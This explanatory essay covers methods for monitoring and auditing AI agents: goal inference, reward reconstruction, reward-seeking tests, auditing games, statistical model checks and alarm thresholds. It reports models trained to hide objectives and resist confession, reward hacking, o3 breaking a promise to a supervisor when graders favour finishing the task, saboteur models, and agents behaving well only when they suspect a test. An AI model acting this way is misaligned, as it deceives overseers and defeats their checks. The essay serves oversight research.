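The researchers then used probes on the model's activations to reconstruct where the model represented itself, the walls and the goal. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, the 58% figure is probably an overestimate. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can look right if the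 goal is slightly misplaced on the reconstructed map. The share of wrong moves that were right on the reconstructed map was 88% in the most open grids that had any errors, but only 37% in mazes.

An agent can also have accurate information and fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in the same model, again in a grid with a key and a door. They estimated the model's beliefs with probes and its rewards with the maximum-entropy formula. The *belief–action gap* is the value an agent loses by not choosing the best action given its beliefs.

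For example, a booking agent that is trying to get low fares assigns a 60% probability to airline A being $100 cheaper than its rival and a 40% probability to the rival being $100 cheaper. If it books the rival, it expects to overpay by $60 on average. If it books A, it expects to overpay by $40. The gap between the two choices is therefore $20, and the remaining $40 is what the agent could save on average by finding out which airline is cheaper before booking.

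In the experiment, the gap, measured in the units of the estimated rewards, fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned. But the model's beliefs, as decoded by the probes, became less precise. Reasoning therefore seemed to help the model use what it knew about the grid without making that knowledge more precise. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

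The estimated rewards were a weak basis for these measurements. In situations not used in the fitting, the rewards predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If inverse reinforcement learning predicts the moves of one small model on a 9 × 9 grid this poorly, a monitor shouldn't rely on it alone to find the goals of an agent that handles a company's email.

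### Recovering the reward a model was trained on

The problem is easier when the observer has the same model before and after training. Any change in behaviour then reveals something about what the training rewarded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use this to study *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a separate reward model, trained on people's judgements, scores a language model's responses. They assume that training makes each response more or less likely according to its reward:

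P(response after training) ∝ P(response before training) × e^(reward / β)

With β = 1, a response that has become four times as likely as another, relative to their starting probabilities, has a reward about 1.4 higher, because ln 4 ≈ 1.4.

There are far too many possible responses to sum over, so the method trains a new network to compare a few at a time. For each prompt, the network scores five responses, one from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. Its scores serve as the reconstructed reward.

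Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five reward models whose scores they could look up. The reconstructed rewards ranked responses much as the real ones did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 (1 is a perfect match). Given two responses, the reconstructed and real rewards scored the same one higher in 84–88% of cases. When the researchers retrained the original model with the reconstructed reward, a judge preferred its responses to those of the first trained model in 46–49% of comparisons, close to a tie.

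The next step is to find which parts of the reward are undesirable. The researchers split the network's internal activity into thousands of features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly on known examples of reward hacking. In a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, which responded to things like repetition, padding and needless caveats. In three tests, a score based on these features was higher for a hacked response than for a clean one 86–91% of the time.

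Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards could produce the same behaviour, but argue that an auditor only needs one that explains the change in behaviour and holds up when used for further training. However, the method needs 100–500 examples of the kind of hacking it is meant to detect, so it may miss an unfamiliar kind. It also needs the model from before training, which outsiders usually don't have. The tests covered single responses, and a long run of tool calls would be harder.

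### Changing what the agent believes

An experiment can tell the two booking agents apart when observation alone can't. If someone shows the agent that the rival carries luggage free, a mistaken agent will start booking the rival, while a biased one will carry on as before. To decide between two explanations, the observer has to find a change that the agent would respond to differently depending on which is true.

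Telling the three biased invoice agents apart takes two such changes. The developer can delete the hidden text from supplier X's invoice and rerun a saved copy, which exposes the agent that was obeying the text. The developer can also add a note stating that no other department has checked the invoice, which should change the behaviour of the agent that believed another department had. An agent whose goal is to enrich X has no reason to respond to either change.

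The agent might respond anyway if it guesses what the note is for. An unusual reminder about checks may lead it to suspect a test and behave well until the test is over. The experiment works best if the agent believes the new information and doesn't connect it with being observed.

### Who the model is trying to please

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to find out whether a model tries to do what its developers intend or what its *grader* rewards, a tendency they call *reward-seeking*. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output, usually in training. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In one example, a user asked a model for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model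 answered 4.

Describing the grader's wishes in the prompt isn't a reliable test, because a capable model may recognise the set-up. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that presented an invented fact as true. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how a model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

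Teaching a model only about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. If the model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. They measured the difference:

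grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users want it and the grader doesn't)

A model that uses *f* 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second has a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the users has a negative gap.

To check the measurement, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since the unmodified version already favoured the grader. A stronger check used models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat on coding tests. Cheating increased the average grader gap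 from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

The team then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The grader and OpenAI's leadership took opposite sides on whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more. This table shows how often the model broke its promise:

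| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary evaluation that made this seem likely could therefore have rated the later version safer. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

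A large gap is better evidence than a small one. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and models didn't always recall the new beliefs during complicated tasks, so a small gap could mean that the training hadn't worked. The method also doesn't reveal why a model seeks its grader's approval. It might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and these motives could lead to different behaviour once nobody is grading.

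This test is for developers to run before deployment, because it requires retraining the model. But the study's definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a deployed agent. If reward-seeking carries over to deployment, an agent could behave well because of what it thinks its monitor wants, and its good record would be weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

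Researchers can check whether an inferred goal is correct only if they already know the true goal. One solution is an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model with a hidden objective and another tries to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models favoured this. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered its objective.

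Interrogation is a poor way to find such an objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public copy of the model, built from Llama 3.3 70B. At first, automated questioning often got the copy to reveal its objective. After further training to resist such questions, it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Its internal activity was more informative, because one feature was active when the model exploited several of the biases. But the same feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

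People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with access to conversations, training data and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rate on a new model could be lower.

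In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) offer a broader test. They planted 14 behaviours in models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

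With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Success depended greatly on how the behaviour had been planted. With the best tool, the investigator identified more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after the stronger training against confession.

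Tools that inspect a model's internals did worse than the best conversational ones, and one meant to make the target more honest reduced success to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use, because it called them too rarely, couldn't tell the useful evidence from the noise, or didn't draw the right hypothesis from it.

These rates don't translate directly into the chance of finding a dangerous goal in a real model. With ten guesses allowed, even a successful audit can leave nine false suspicions to investigate. Many of the planted behaviours are habits, such as flattery, which show up in ordinary conversation far more readily than a goal the model acts on only when it has an opportunity. Some of the planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models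 before testing a new auditing method. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The new method worked on all seven, but there may have been little for an auditor to find in the other six.

Every AuditBench model contains something for an auditor to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

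An audit before deployment can improve monitoring afterwards. If the audit finds that a model favours supplier X, the company can add that behaviour to the monitor's list of types and raise its prior. If the audit finds nothing, the company should lower the prior but not to zero, because an auditor that catches 58% of hidden behaviours misses 42%. With a prior of 2% and no false alarms, a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour to about 0.85%.

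## Checking whether the model is wrong

Until an audit adds a new behaviour to the list of types, the monitor can only explain the agent's actions using the types already listed. One of them will always be ranked most probable, even if all of them are wrong, because the posterior only compares the listed types with one another and its probabilities must add up to 1.

### A high posterior with a poor fit

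Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices, 20 of them from supplier X, and treats X like everyone else. This table compares its actions with what a careful agent would do on average:

| Action | Careful agent | This agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check the order | 160 | 186 |
| Pay unchecked | 10 | 10 |
| Refer to a person | 30 | 4 |

The posterior probability of the careful type is well over 99%. A hasty agent would have paid about 80 invoices unchecked, and a biased one would have paid most of X's unchecked, so both types fit much worse. But the careful type fits badly too. The standard deviation of its number of referrals is √(200 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 5, so four referrals is about five standard deviations too few. The probability that a careful agent would refer so few is about one in two billion. This agent has almost stopped asking for help, and it may be settling doubtful cases that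 a person should see.

Adding up surprise doesn't expose the problem either. The run's total surprise under the careful baseline is 114 bits, while a careful agent averages 177 bits over 200 invoices. The total is too low because the agent has replaced a fairly rare action with the most common one. A monitor that reacts only to high surprise would rate this run as more normal than an average careful run.

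Albrecht and Stone point out that a model can hold all the posterior probability and still be wrong by almost any amount, as long as it gave the observed actions nonzero probability. One can instead treat the model as a hypothesis and test whether to reject it. Some game-playing programs do this by comparing the predicted frequency of each action with its observed frequency over a window of past actions, much like the comparison in the table.

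Overall frequencies are a poor test of a model whose predictions change from one step to the next. Suppose a type predicts that an agent will check 90% of invoices in the morning and 10% in the afternoon, but the agent does the opposite. If half the invoices arrive in the morning, the predicted and actual rates are both 50% overall, and comparing them shows no difference.

### A test for changing predictions

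Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe a test that works with any agent model that gives a probability for each action. It has five steps:

1. Each time the agent acts, the monitor also draws an action at random from the model's prediction for that moment. This produces two lists, one of observed actions and one of sampled actions.
2. The monitor scores both lists with several *score functions*, which measure how well a list of actions fits the model's predictions.
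3. It subtracts the sampled list's scores from the observed list's and averages the differences.
4. It draws *N* more lists from the model and compares each with the sampled list in the same way. The results show how large a difference to expect by chance if the model is right.
5. It fits a curve to those *N* results and uses the curve to compute a *p-value*, which measures how unusual the real difference would be if the model were right. If the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.01, the monitor rejects the model.

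The researchers used three score functions. One divides the model's probability for each action taken by its probability for the most likely action at that moment, then averages the results. For the careful type, a check scores 0.80 / 0.80 = 1, a referral scores 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.19 and an unchecked payment scores 0.06. A careful agent averages 0.83 over 200 invoices, give or take 0.02, while the agent in the table scores 0.94. This is grounds for rejecting the model, because the test rejects scores that are too high as well as too low.

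Another score function compares the probability of the action taken with the probabilities of actions sampled from the model. The last measures how much the agent's overall action frequencies overlap with the model's average predictions. For the agent in the table, the overlap is 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

With *K* score functions *z*₁ to *z*_K, the averaged difference after *t* actions is:

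*T* = (1/*t*) Σ_τ Σ_k *w*_k [*z*_k(observed actions up to τ) − *z*_k(sampled actions up to τ)]

Here τ runs from 1 to *t*, and each weight *w*_k is normally 1/*K*. Combining the scores helps because each fails to detect some errors. For example, if a model gives every action the same probability, the first two scores are 1 whatever the agent does. If the agent in fact always takes the same action, only the overlap can reveal the error.

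Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the random variation in *T* eventually follows a normal distribution. Because the distribution can be lopsided early on, they fit a *skew-normal* curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side. They then approximate the p-value by dividing the curve's height at the observed difference by its height at the peak. This test is stricter than one using an ordinary p-value, because it takes a larger difference to reject a model at the same threshold. On a symmetrical bell curve, the height falls to 1% of the peak about three standard deviations from the centre, and a true model would produce a difference at least that large only about 0.2% of the time.

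*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* notes that several types, weighted by their posteriors, amount to a single type. A monitor that predicts with several types at once can therefore test its combined forecast instead of testing each type separately.

### How well the test works

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on simulated agents that drew each action from a new random set of probabilities. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with the correct model and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the test's decision was correct at nearly every step, whether the agents had 2, 10 or 20 possible actions.

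The overlap score alone was very bad at detecting wrong models, because over a long run these random agents all take each action about equally often. Adding either of the other scores solved this, but one pairing needed far more evidence when there were more actions. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* plots the p-values for wrong models falling over 500 steps for 2 actions, 20,000 for 10 and 50,000 for 20. An agent that handles 100 invoices a day, one per step, would take more than six months to reach 20,000 steps.

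The test takes little computation. Fifty extra lists were enough even with 20 possible actions, and ten still gave an average accuracy of 90%. With 20 actions and 100 lists, one round of the test took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor, including the time to refit the curve. Most rounds took less than one millisecond because the program refitted the curve less often as evidence accumulated.

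The test did worse with agents that reacted to the other player. In 78 small games with three kinds of adaptive agent, including decision trees and neural networks, it usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. A decision tree chooses its next action by following a branch that depends on the other player's past moves. If the other player never makes the moves that lead to a branch, the test has no evidence about what the agent would do there.

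Accuracy improved considerably, especially for the decision trees, when the other player moved at random and so visited more branches. Accuracy stayed fairly low for the neural networks, partly because two different networks could have almost identical action probabilities. The invoice monitor's model can likewise pass every test and still be wrong about supplier Y if Y never sends an invoice.

### Testing after every action

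A deployed monitor has no natural point at which to run a single test. If it tests after every action and acts on the first rejection, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps analysing data until something looks significant. The accuracy figures above don't show the problem because they measure the share of steps at which the test's decision was correct. A test that is right at 99% of 10,000 steps can still reject a correct model 100 times.

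Their method works like a bet against the model. The monitor chooses an alternative policy and starts with a stake of 1. After each action, it multiplies the stake by this ratio:

P(action | alternative) / P(action | model)

Suppose the alternative is an agent that rarely asks for help, with probabilities of 0.93 for checking, 0.05 for paying unchecked and 0.02 for referring. Each check multiplies the stake by 0.93 / 0.80 = 1.16, each unchecked payment leaves it unchanged, and each referral multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.15 = 0.13. If the agent is careful, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the chance that the stake will ever reach 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor watches. If the agent matches the alternative, the stake reaches 100 after roughly 50 invoices.

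Statisticians call such a multiplier an *e-value*. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) also uses e-values to judge deployed agents, because ordinary p-values are often invalid when the data determine when the test stops. Companies already use such tests to decide whether to release new software.

The monitor doesn't have to know in advance how the agent will deviate. It can divide its stake among several alternatives and add up the winnings. With ten alternatives, the bet on the right one has to grow by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, which takes about 23 more invoices in this example.

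Rare deviations take much longer to detect. In a simulated soccer game, Gauthier and colleagues had an attacker follow a timid policy a fraction ε of the time and its normal policy otherwise. Detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², so an agent that deviates 1% of the time takes about 100 times as long to detect as one that deviates 10% of the time. The same pattern appeared in a predator-and-prey game where the monitor didn't know ε.

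This version of the test needs the probabilities of the policy the agent is supposed to follow. For a language-model agent, the monitor usually has only its own predictions, so a rejection shows that those predictions are wrong. It doesn't establish that the agent has changed or done anything improper.

### What to do after a rejection

The company should first find out why the model failed. Perhaps a manager told the agent to refer only invoices above a certain amount, so the careful row is out of date. The size of the error also matters, since no model is exactly right and a large enough sample will reveal any flaw. If the agent refers 14% of invoices instead of the predicted 15%, the gap will reach three standard deviations after about 11,500 invoices, but the company has little reason to act on such a small difference. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend combining p-values with other evidence.

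If the error matters, the company can widen the type space by writing a new row for agents that rarely ask for help, or by adding a type that learns its probabilities from the agent's actions. Such a type might count how often the agent takes each action, starting each count at one. The sequence of 200 actions in the table is about 900,000 times as probable under this type as under the careful type. Even with a prior of 0.1%, the learning type would end up with nearly all the posterior probability. It fits almost any steady behaviour, so if its posterior is high, the company can conclude that none of the handwritten types describes the agent. A person still has to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable.

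If a monitor uses a trained predictor or classifier, the company can retrain that model on recent traces. It should then test the model on later actions, because a model usually fits the data it was trained on. Someone should also review the traces before the company uses them as examples of normal behaviour. Otherwise the monitor may learn to treat an agent that never asks for help as normal.

Both repairs take time, so the monitor needs a safe way to decide in the meantime. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest a default plan such as a *maximin* strategy, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose an unchecked payment could lose the company $10,000, while a referral costs at most $5 of someone's time. A monitor using maximin would refer the invoice, whatever the probability of fraud. It would also refer all the other invoices, at up to $5 each, so the strategy is too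 expensive to use for long.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A model can pass all these tests and still fail when the agent's situation changes. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, gives a simple proof that if two mechanisms respond identically to every experiment an observer can run, repeating the experiments cannot tell them apart. The observer needs a different kind of experiment or access to the model's internal states. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if an agent can react to signs of testing, good behaviour in any finite set of safety tests is compatible with very different behaviour elsewhere.

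In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new situation from its past behaviour. They assume the agent has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the best average result. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the outcomes, and also knows what the agent is trying to maximise. Knowing what it maximises avoids the problem that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

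Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original environment. But many world models can be correct about that environment and still make different predictions about a new one.

They define two degrees of predictability. An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every world model that fits the data makes some other decision better. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one. When the agent has only two options, ruling out one leaves the other, so the two definitions are equivalent.

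Their first theorem covers a change that fixes some feature *Z* of the environment at a value *z*. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions, *a* and *b*, for which:

*m*_a *q*_a / (*q*_a + *r*_a) − (*m*_b *q*_b + *r*_b) / (*q*_b + *r*_b) > 0

All these quantities come from the original environment, and the subscript shows which decision the agent made there. *q* is the probability that *Z* had the value *z* and the case matched what the agent knows about the present one. *r* is the probability that *Z* had some other value. *m* is the average result in the cases that *q* covers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first fraction is the worst result the agent could expect from *a* after the change, given the data. The second is the best it could expect from *b*. If the worst case for *a* is better than the best case for *b*, the agent will not choose *b*.

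### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients' blood pressure has two possible levels, *Z* = 0 and *Z* = 1. In the original environment, 40% of patients have *Z* = 1. The system knows exactly how often patients at each level recover with each treatment:

| Outcome in the original environment | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
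|---|---|---|
| *Z* = 1, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| *Z* = 1, doesn't recover | 20% | 0% |
| *Z* = 0, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| *Z* = 0, doesn't recover | 40% | 40% |

Overall, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0, so the system chooses treatment 1. Suppose every patient also takes a second drug that sets *Z* to 1. The system must choose a treatment with no other information about the patient, so both denominators in the theorem equal 1.

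The data show what happens to the 40% of patients who already had *Z* = 1, but not how the other 60% would respond after the drug changed their blood pressure. Any number of them might recover, from none to all, so the recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100% with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0.

To rule out treatment 0, the observer compares the worst case for treatment 1 with the best case for treatment 0, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. To rule out treatment 1, the observer makes the same comparison with the treatments swapped, which gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Neither difference is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

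The paper gives two world models that match the table exactly. In the first, 80% of patients would recover with treatment 1 after the second drug, and 20% with treatment 0. In the second, 40% would recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. A system with the first world model would keep choosing treatment 1, while a system with the second would switch to treatment 0. The observer could not tell which world model the system has, however much data they had from the original environment.

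The observer would do better if the new condition had already been common. Suppose 90% of patients had *Z* = 1 from the start, all of them recovered with treatment 1, and a third of them recovered with treatment 0. The recovery rate would be at least 90% with treatment 1 and at most 30% + 10% = 40% with treatment 0, so the system would certainly choose treatment 1.

### Relaxing the assumptions

A real agent may have slightly wrong beliefs or pursue a goal close to the intended one, and the observer may not know exactly what has changed. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example for several such cases. Each number in the table is a lower limit on how much better the system believes one treatment is than the other. The observer can rule out the worse treatment only if the number is above zero.

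| Case | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's beliefs can differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues its own idea of health, which is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The new patients are older and 90% have *Z* = 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The observer and the system know only that something about *Z* has changed | −1 | −1 |

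The figures for inaccurate beliefs come from a random search, so the true limits may be slightly lower. The −1s in the last row mean that past behaviour gives the observer no information. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds for any data when the change is completely unspecified. They also consider agents that ignore small differences between options. For such an agent, the observer can rule out a decision only if another is better by more than some minimum amount.

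If the agent is grounded in several environments, the observer can narrow the range by using the most informative data from each. Knowing part of the causal structure also narrows it. For example, the observer may know that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause once some third factor is known.

Judging an agent's intentions can be harder still. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a medical system believes that a patient would have done better as a member of another ethnic group. The paper proves that the observer can never use the system's behaviour to rule out a believed difference of zero, or to show that the believed difference is small. The observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the system intends to be fair or unfair by this standard.

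### Learning more from experiments

A developer can experiment on an agent as well as watch it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent whose goal is known and which makes good decisions under many different changes to its environment. In principle, an experimenter can work out such an agent's causal model from its decisions.

The method is to find the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent chooses between treatment A, which works only for patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B, which it believes cures half of all patients. The experimenter varies the share of patients with the condition and tells the agent the share each time. If the agent switches from B to A when the share passes 62.5%, it must consider the treatments equally good at that point, so it believes A cures 0.5 / 0.625 = 80% of patients with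 the condition.

Repeating this for other variables recovers the rest of the causal model exactly if the agent always chooses perfectly, or approximately if it makes small mistakes. But the theorem assumes that the agent makes a single decision, that this decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its result, and that an unlimited number of exact answers is available. Levine lists the number of experiments needed in practice as an open problem.

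A related result covers agents that pursue long sequences of goals. The error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of steps in the sequence, so making the sequence four times as long halves the error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random. Language-model agents often do both, but the result still applies only to agents competent at a wide range of tasks.

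### What a monitor can still conclude

A monitor can estimate how far to trust its model by measuring how much of the new situation it has already seen. Suppose 40% of invoices used to arrive with a purchase order attached, and the agent checked 90% of those. The company then has its suppliers attach one to every invoice. The monitor has never seen how the agent treats invoices like the other 60% when they have an order attached, so the agent's new check rate across all invoices could be from 36% to 96%. If 95% of invoices had already come with an order, the range would be only 85.5% to 90.5%.

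These ranges include every possibility that fits the data, even far-fetched ones. The monitor can still make a forecast within the range, for example by assuming that the agent will treat all orders alike. But the forecast depends on that assumption, which more data of the same kind can't confirm. A wide range also doesn't mean that the agent is likely to misbehave. In the medical example, the switch to treatment 0 might be the right decision.

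The developer can often supply the missing evidence by giving a saved copy of the agent some of the new invoices and simulating the payments. This works as long as the copy behaves as the deployed agent would. Until someone runs this test, the monitor should treat its old model as untested for these invoices and check more of them.

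## Measuring accuracy and setting the alarm threshold

Each check takes someone's time, and most checks find nothing wrong, so a company has to decide how suspicious a run must look before a person examines it. Most monitors give each run a score, such as the probability that it is bad, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, the company needs to know what mistakes the monitor makes at different thresholds.

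### Measures of accuracy

The *detection rate* is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more runs of both kinds, so catching more bad runs with the same monitor usually means more false alarms.

*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are bad. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless runs that are flagged. When the *base rate*, the share of all runs that are bad, is very low, nearly all flagged runs can be harmless even if the monitor flags only 5% of harmless runs.

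Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds with a single number, the *AUROC*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of harmless runs score above every bad run, and the other 99% score below every bad run. The AUROC is 0.99, but on a day with 100,000 runs, nearly all of them harmless, any threshold low enough to catch a bad run would also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

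A monitor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often runs turn out to be bad. For example, 20% of the runs to which it gives a 20% chance of being bad should be bad. A monitor that gives every bad run 60% and every harmless run 40% ranks runs perfectly but is badly calibrated. Calibration is hard to check for small probabilities. Among 10,000 runs given a probability of 0.05%, only about five should be bad, and someone has to examine all 10,000 to find out.

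### When bad runs are rare

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 9 or 10 of the bad runs and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 530 is real.

The same monitor looks far better when bad runs are common, as in the benchmarks where Goodfire found reward hacking in at least half the runs:

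| Base rate | Real alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.19% |

A higher detection rate would barely raise precision in the last row, because even a monitor that caught all ten bad runs would reach only 0.2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

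The company can instead add a second stage. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor rereads the flagged runs and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. This leaves 8 or 9 real cases and about 50 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven is real.

### Choosing the threshold

If the scores are calibrated, the company can work out which runs deserve a person's attention. A review is worth its cost when:

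P(bad) × harm prevented > cost of the review

If an unchecked payment could lose $10,000 and a five-minute review costs $5, a person should look at any run with more than a 0.05% chance of being bad. The threshold should also reflect how much harm each type of agent could do. If a biased agent could do ten times as much harm as a hasty one, the company should review it at a tenth of the probability and leave the priors unchanged.

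By this rule, all 5,009 alarms from the first monitor would be worth reviewing. Each has, on average, a 0.19% chance of being real, so a review prevents about $19 of harm. But the reviews would take 417 hours a day, full-time work for 52 people. They might also become careless after hundreds of false alarms, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did after approving many routine commands.

The next table shows whether the second stage is worth using. The totals add the cost of reviews to the harm from missed runs, assuming that people recognise every bad run they see and prevent the harm:

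| | Alarms for people to review | Bad runs missed per day | Daily cost at $10,000 per bad run | Daily cost at $100,000 per bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 5,009 | 0.5 | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| Both stages | 59 | 1.45 | $15,000 | $145,000 |

The second stage saves almost $25,000 a day in reviews but misses nearly one more bad run a day. It is worth using if a bad run costs less than about $26,000. Above that, the company would do better to pay for all the reviews or find a second stage that misses fewer bad runs.

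### Errors that monitors share

The estimate of 50 false alarms assumes that the second stage's errors are independent of the first's. This is often untrue, because harmless runs that trigger one monitor tend to trigger another. For example, a run in which an engineer asks an agent to scan the company's own network for security holes could trigger both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake:

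P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. In the example, the false-positive rates are 5% and 1%. With ρ = 0, both monitors wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless runs, which gives the 50 false alarms. With ρ = 0.25, they both flag 0.59%, or about 590 runs a day. The company can avoid this underestimate by measuring the second stage on harmless runs that the first stage has flagged, rather than ordinary ones.

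Overlap between the two stages' misses makes little difference in this chain, because a bad run escapes if either stage passes it. Both stages will flag between 8.5 and 9 real cases a day, depending on how much their misses overlap. The overlap matters much more when the second monitor is meant to catch what the first one lets through. If one monitor misses 10% of bad runs and the other misses 5%, both miss only 0.5% when their errors are independent, but as many as 5% when they overlap completely.

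To measure real correlations, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims in their written answers, and 9.1% according to activation probes. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for written answers). These figures are for pairs of probes or pairs of written answers, so the errors of a probe and a model that reads text could overlap by a different amount.

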